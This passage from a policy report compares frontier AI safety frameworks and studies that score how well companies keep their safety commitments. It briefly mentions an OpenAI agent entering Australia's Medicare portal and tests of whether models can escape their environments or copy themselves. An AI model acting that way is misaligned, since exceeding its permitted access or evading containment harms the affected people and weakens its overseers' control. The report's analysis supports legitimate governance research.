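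This argument is plausible for agents in daily use, but it has two weak points. OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work in the United States, which makes "own use in the Union" hard to prove. The argument also relies on a recital to fill a gap in the article on general-purpose models, and a recital can help judges interpret an article but can't override it. Even if Pistillo is right, the Act would still be hard to apply to the Hugging Face breach, because he accepts that it probably doesn't cover tests before any deployment.

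The Commission may have a safer way to act if the companies later sell the same models in the EU. Under the recital that excludes prototypes, the duties still apply once such a model goes on the market. Both companies also signed the EU Code, which calls for managing risk throughout a model's life, including during development before release. After the launch, the AI Office could therefore ask whether the company had contained the model properly during testing. Constantin reports that the Commission's first requests for information already covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

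That route would not cover a model the company never sells in Europe, no matter how dangerous tests showed it to be. Pistillo notes that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models, it could still cover a company's internal use of weaker, specialised systems. Legislators probably didn't intend that result, but a court may decide that only they can correct it.

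## How closely the frameworks agree and how far practice follows

Several research groups have counted which safeguards the frameworks share and found broad agreement, though lawyers may argue for years about the scope of a single article. Other groups have scored companies on whether they keep their promises, and most of the scores are low.

### What the texts share

CSIS compared nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026: six bills from US states, the EU Code, the Seoul Commitments and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. Four measures appear in all nine: the developer writes a safety policy, publishes it, assesses the risks of its models and takes steps to reduce them. Every framework except Anthropic's proposal also covers security. The nine differ much more in which companies, models and harms they cover.

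Six of the nine frameworks are American state bills, so the nine show less agreement than their number suggests. Governor Newsom vetoed one of the bills, SB 1047, and the Michigan and Massachusetts bills had not passed. The six also influenced one another, which makes them closer to one source than to six. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect" in which the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards SB 53 once California had settled on its final version. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, has since borrowed the same core.

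CSIS also has to treat quite different rules as the same measure. For example, it counts both California's full policies, posted online with some redactions, and the EU Code's summaries as publication.

### The same twelve policies, counted and scored

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is the most useful count of what companies' policies contain. In December 2025, METR checked twelve companies' policies for nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some kind of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, and seven include a commitment to tests that draw out everything a model can do. Nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Six have both, and only Cohere's has neither.

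Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) scored policies from the same twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and judged them much less favorably. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy got 0 percent on a criterion it didn't mention, 25 percent for addressing it partly, and up to 100 percent for an exemplary treatment. Phrases such as "may consider" scored lower than firm promises. Anthropic's policy scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

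The two groups divided up the subject differently, so the rows below match only roughly.

| Subject | Policies that cover it, by METR's count | Median score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 12 of 12 | 21% |
| Accountability and governance | 12 of 12 | 20% |
| Thresholds and risk analysis | 9 of 12 | 17% |

METR counts a company with a short passage on accountability the same as one that has built a whole system for it. SaferAI's researchers looked for specific arrangements, such as a senior executive in charge of risk. The median score on that criterion was zero, and seven of the twelve policies scored zero on internal audit.

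The scores are low partly because the benchmark holds AI companies to the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. The researchers call it aspirational. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had on each criterion would score 54 percent, which may be a fairer target. The typical company could therefore triple its score by adopting provisions that other companies already have.

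Companies could improve most by copying one another in governance, where adopting the best existing provisions would earn a score of 75 percent. Their failure to do so seems to reflect reluctance more than ignorance, since steps such as appointing a risk officer require no new science. In risk analysis, even the best provisions would score only 39 percent, probably because nobody yet knows how to do some of it well.

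A high score wouldn't prove that a policy is good. The researchers checked whether a policy describes a process, so a company could score well on thresholds even if it set them far too high. SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, which came third with 24 percent, ahead of Google DeepMind with 20 percent. The researchers disclose this, and it doesn't necessarily mean they were biased, since a policy written with SaferAI's help will naturally contain what SaferAI looks for, but it shows how much a company's rank depends on who chose the criteria.

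Both studies used Anthropic's policy from before the February 2026 revision, so their findings on halting are out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the index's reviewers, who described the changes as "moving the goalposts".

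METR had counted all four companies as having conditions for halting both deployment and development. Without them, the count drops from nine to five for deployment and from eight to four for development. These lower figures understate how many companies have any commitment at all. OpenAI's policy, for example, set a condition for release that it could relax only under its clause about rivals. But METR's original figures never measured how many companies would stop regardless of what their rivals did, because they included OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose policies already had such clauses. The remaining policies come from Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI, none of which is among the top three companies in the index.

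### Did the EU Code describe what companies already did?

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), working with Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, checked how far companies' existing practices matched the draft EU Code. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, they searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety policies and reports on individual models, for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

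The mapping helps answer the complaint that the EU Code asks for things nobody does. It is weaker evidence of agreement, because seven or more companies may have had no relevant passage on a given measure. A relevant passage could also be a plan, or an account of one test on one model. The researchers say they were not judging compliance, and the drafters changed the Code's text before publishing it. CSIS cites the mapping as finding "a great deal of alignment", but a collection of quotations can't support a claim that strong.

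### Governments without a frontier developer

Most countries have to deal with AI models built elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what such governments have put in place. It defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has influence as a market or rule-maker. The sample includes the EU, Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria.

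The researchers read the legal texts provision by provision and sorted them into four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have something in at least three areas. But only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires a model's developer to evaluate it. (The study separates evaluation from risk assessment, so a law like South Korea's, which requires developers to assess risks, need not count.)

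Many of these governments have set up bodies that can test models, but almost none of those bodies can act on the results. The prohibitions cover uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so the authorities can mostly act only after someone misuses a system.

Counting provisions is again a limited measure. Eleven jurisdictions cover all four areas, but only five have more than one provision in each. The paper is also a working draft, and several of the countries are still writing their laws, including Kenya and Nigeria, whose drafts contain some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample.

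In their World Internet Conference report, Qiao and colleagues reached a similar result using a different method. They used public information up to August 31, 2026, to rate how prepared 24 countries were on 22 indicators. About two-thirds of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. Only about a fifth had them for reducing risks and controlling deployment, and about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses. Fewer than 30 percent had them for passing warnings across borders. Australia needed such arrangements when an OpenAI agent entered its Medicare portal.

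These ratings are based on public documents, so a country with a well-staffed but secretive agency would score badly. Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income and only three are lower-middle- or low-income. The writers also warn against treating the results as a ranking. Still, the two studies used different methods and samples, and both found that governments have been quicker to set up institutions and standards than to control what developers release.

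### Who published a policy after Seoul

The Seoul pledge to publish a safety policy should be the easiest of the companies' promises to check. The deadline was February 2025, but by METR's count, eight of the twenty signatories still had no policy in December 2025.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI name only six companies that failed to publish a safety policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The two missing from their list are IBM and Samsung. Qiao and colleagues cite a document that IBM calls an AI safety and governance framework, so part of the difference may be due to what counts as a safety policy.

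Some of the six companies were still late in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu (now Z.ai) had no published policy, and recommended in its index that Mistral publish a full one. The index uses evidence up to June 3, 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. It doesn't cover the other four companies, so probably between two and six were still late.

At least 60 percent of the signatories therefore did what they promised, though some did so late. That is a respectable rate for a pledge with no penalty for breaking it. But judging by SaferAI's scores, many of the policies commit the companies to little.

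### The White House commitments

Companies' older promises to the Biden White House have been checked more thoroughly. In 2023, it persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on subjects such as testing, security and watermarks, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 for the answers.

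The average company satisfied 53 percent of the questions. OpenAI did best, with 25 out of 30, and Apple did worst, with 4. The first group of companies to sign averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the second group. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business was closer to what the commitments described.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper reports an average of 17 percent for this commitment in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results. Only the lower average fits the paper's other figures. The remaining five companies each scored at most two points on the three questions, so all 16 companies together earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21 percent.

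A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company protected its weights, though it may have done so. The companies had promised to protect the weights but hadn't promised to explain how, and they have good reason to keep some of the details from thieves. A year later, METR found a section on weight security in 11 of 12 safety policies. Both results can be right, because it's hard for a company to prove to the public that it has the security its policy promises.

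The scoring could also be too generous. Companies averaged 92 percent on watermarks, partly because those that made no images or audio passed automatically. Because the commitments were vaguely worded, the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 judgements. Even when a "yes" was well supported, the company might have done the same without the commitment.

### Grades for nine companies

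The more recent *AI Safety Index* covers more than promises. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including test results, past incidents and whistleblower policies. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts were harshest on the companies' plans for keeping control of far more powerful AI, where no company got above a D+.

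The grades partly measure how much a company tells the Future of Life Institute. The five companies that answered its questionnaire took the top five places. Answering earns credit directly, because it is one of the 37 indicators, though careful companies may also be more willing to answer. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. A company could decline to endorse that statement and still test its models well. The institute also keeps the seven experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed.

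The table compares companies that appear in at least two of the three exercises. A dash means that the researchers didn't include the company.

| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House commitments, end of 2024 | Stelling and colleagues: safety policies, 2025 | Future of Life Institute: overall grade, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
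| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | F |

OpenAI received five-sixths of the marks in one assessment and one-third in another, so a percentage means little without the scoring criteria. The companies' ranking is more consistent, with OpenAI and Anthropic in the top two places each time, although the researchers looked at different evidence and covered different years.

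None of this settles whether companies follow their own policies when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. The record is mixed. CSIS points out that Anthropic acted consistently with its Seoul pledge when it withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026.

The clearest bad example is xAI. According to Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on its tests, though it had promised to share such results. xAI's draft policy had contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4's hacking ability exceeded. The final policy, published in August, left those thresholds out. There may have been a good reason, but outsiders could not tell whether there was.

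### Why the texts converged

The similarity between the frameworks can be traced to 2023, when METR proposed the idea of a safety policy. The first company adopted one that September, and the Seoul Commitments, the EU Code and SB 53 then incorporated the idea in turn. METR's count of how many policies share certain elements therefore partly measures how far its own idea has spread.

The idea spread through people who worked on AI governance in more than one place. CSIS notes that Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and soon afterwards chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair for the EU Code and co-wrote the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned. State legislators coordinated their bills, and many of the same civil society groups, some with the same funders, worked in both the US and Europe. The same companies also worked in both,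 because only a handful can afford to build frontier models.

CSIS doubts that the "Brussels effect", in which companies and governments elsewhere end up adopting EU rules, explains much here. The first influential document on governing frontier models was President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Most of the state bills took their computing threshold from that order, and the EU's negotiators used it as a benchmark for theirs.

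European rules could change what companies do even if they didn't shape American laws. Schwab and colleagues review the arguments for and against this. European privacy law spread because companies had to rebuild their data systems for Europe and saw no point in running a weaker system elsewhere. With AI, by contrast, a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra documents only for Europe. The counterargument is that most of the EU Code's safeguards apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would be expensive.

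Each argument seems right about part of the EU Code. Its safeguards are more likely to spread beyond Europe than its transparency requirements. A company that trains its model to refuse biology questions for European customers will probably not train a more dangerous version for Americans, but it can easily send the AI Office a full account of the remaining risk and give California only a summary.

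Industry pressure also made the texts more alike. CSIS shows that the state bills lost their most controversial provisions, such as the shutdown duty, before becoming law. The remaining provisions mostly required what large companies already did or could accept. Expert opinion alone would have produced a different list. In a 2024 survey of 76 experts on 27 possible measures, respondents particularly emphasized outside scrutiny, which most of the American laws left optional.

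The EU Code could link rules even more closely to industry practice. It requires companies to meet the "state of the art" in several places. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), published by The Future Society, a non-profit, points out that the Code doesn't settle what makes a practice state of the art or who should help to advance it. The Future Society wants the wider community of experts to do that work. If regulators looked only at what the leading companies do, those companies would be setting their own standard.

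### Whether China reached the same view independently

China should be the best test of whether anyone arrived at these safeguards separately, because its government took no part in the EU Code or the American laws. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) says that other jurisdictions are "independently reaching similar conclusions" about catastrophic risks and the measures needed to manage them.

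Their evidence supports this better for the risks than for the measures. China's concern with AI disasters grew partly out of its own system for handling emergencies, which dates from the early 2000s and owes little to Californian technology companies. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidance from September 2025 sorts AI incidents into four severity levels and applies the same four phases that officials use for floods and epidemics, from prevention to recovery.

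Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require developers to have safety policies, which means that regulators don't yet require them. The closest Chinese example, the Shanghai framework with its red and yellow lines, uses some of the same biology tests as Western developers. A Chinese government institute's report on AI security also refers to risk frameworks from the EU, the UK and major AI developers. Chinese experts have evidently read the same documents as experts elsewhere, which makes their agreement less independent.

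Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which also covers the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". These pledges are close in substance to parts of the Seoul Commitments, but no study in this report scores companies on whether they have kept them.

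### How much the agreement proves

Agreement between independent experts is good evidence that a safeguard works, and the evidence strengthens quickly as more of them agree. Suppose a competent group is twice as likely to recommend a safeguard that works as one that doesn't, and the odds that a given safeguard works are initially even. One recommendation raises the odds to 2 to 1, and nine independent recommendations raise them to 512 to 1. But if all nine documents rely on the same group's judgment, the odds are still only 2 to 1. With three independent sources, they would be 8 to 1.

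CSIS's nine frameworks overlap so much that they are much closer to one or three independent sources than to nine. Another legislature adopting the same list is therefore no reason to be more confident in the shared safeguards, though the overlap doesn't make them wrong.

The frameworks' agreement is better evidence that a safeguard is workable than that it is sufficient. Companies that will have to pay for a safeguard have a reason to call it unworkable, so when a dozen of them adopt it, it probably is workable. But companies and legislators also had reasons to settle on measures that cost little, and those may not be sufficient. The agreement on which disasters to prepare for also deserves some weight, because Chinese officials share much of the list and came to it partly through their own emergency planning.

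The people who measure agreement overlap as well. Lily Stelling and Siméon Campos worked on both the Oxford mapping and SaferAI's scoring. Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos worked on SaferAI's scoring and contributed to the World Internet Conference report. Yi Zeng co-led that report and was one of the seven experts who graded companies for the *AI Safety Index*. Bommasani, who helped draft the EU Code, is also an author of the White House study. A shared blind spot could easily pass from the frameworks into the studies that check them, although the same people don't always produce the same results and such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field.

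### Who is missing from the samples

CSIS's nine frameworks include no national law from Asia, Africa or Latin America, and CSIS notes that voices from the Global South are absent. Of the twelve companies in METR's count and SaferAI's scoring, only Naver and G42 have their headquarters outside Europe and North America. All 16 companies in the White House study are American, Canadian or British. By contrast, three of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* are Chinese.

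The bias matters most for China, whose developers publish many of the strongest downloadable models. Researchers who score published documents will give low marks to a company that tests its models but keeps the results private. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can hack or copy themselves, but it hasn't released the results. An F may therefore understate what DeepSeek does, though it is a fair grade for what the company has shown the people who download its models.

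The two studies of governments cover far more of the world, but they describe laws and institutions rather than developers. Apart from some benchmark results in the *AI Safety Index*, none of the counts and scores measures whether a safeguard works. A company could raise its SaferAI score from 18 to 54 percent by rewriting its policy, without making its biology filter any harder to break.
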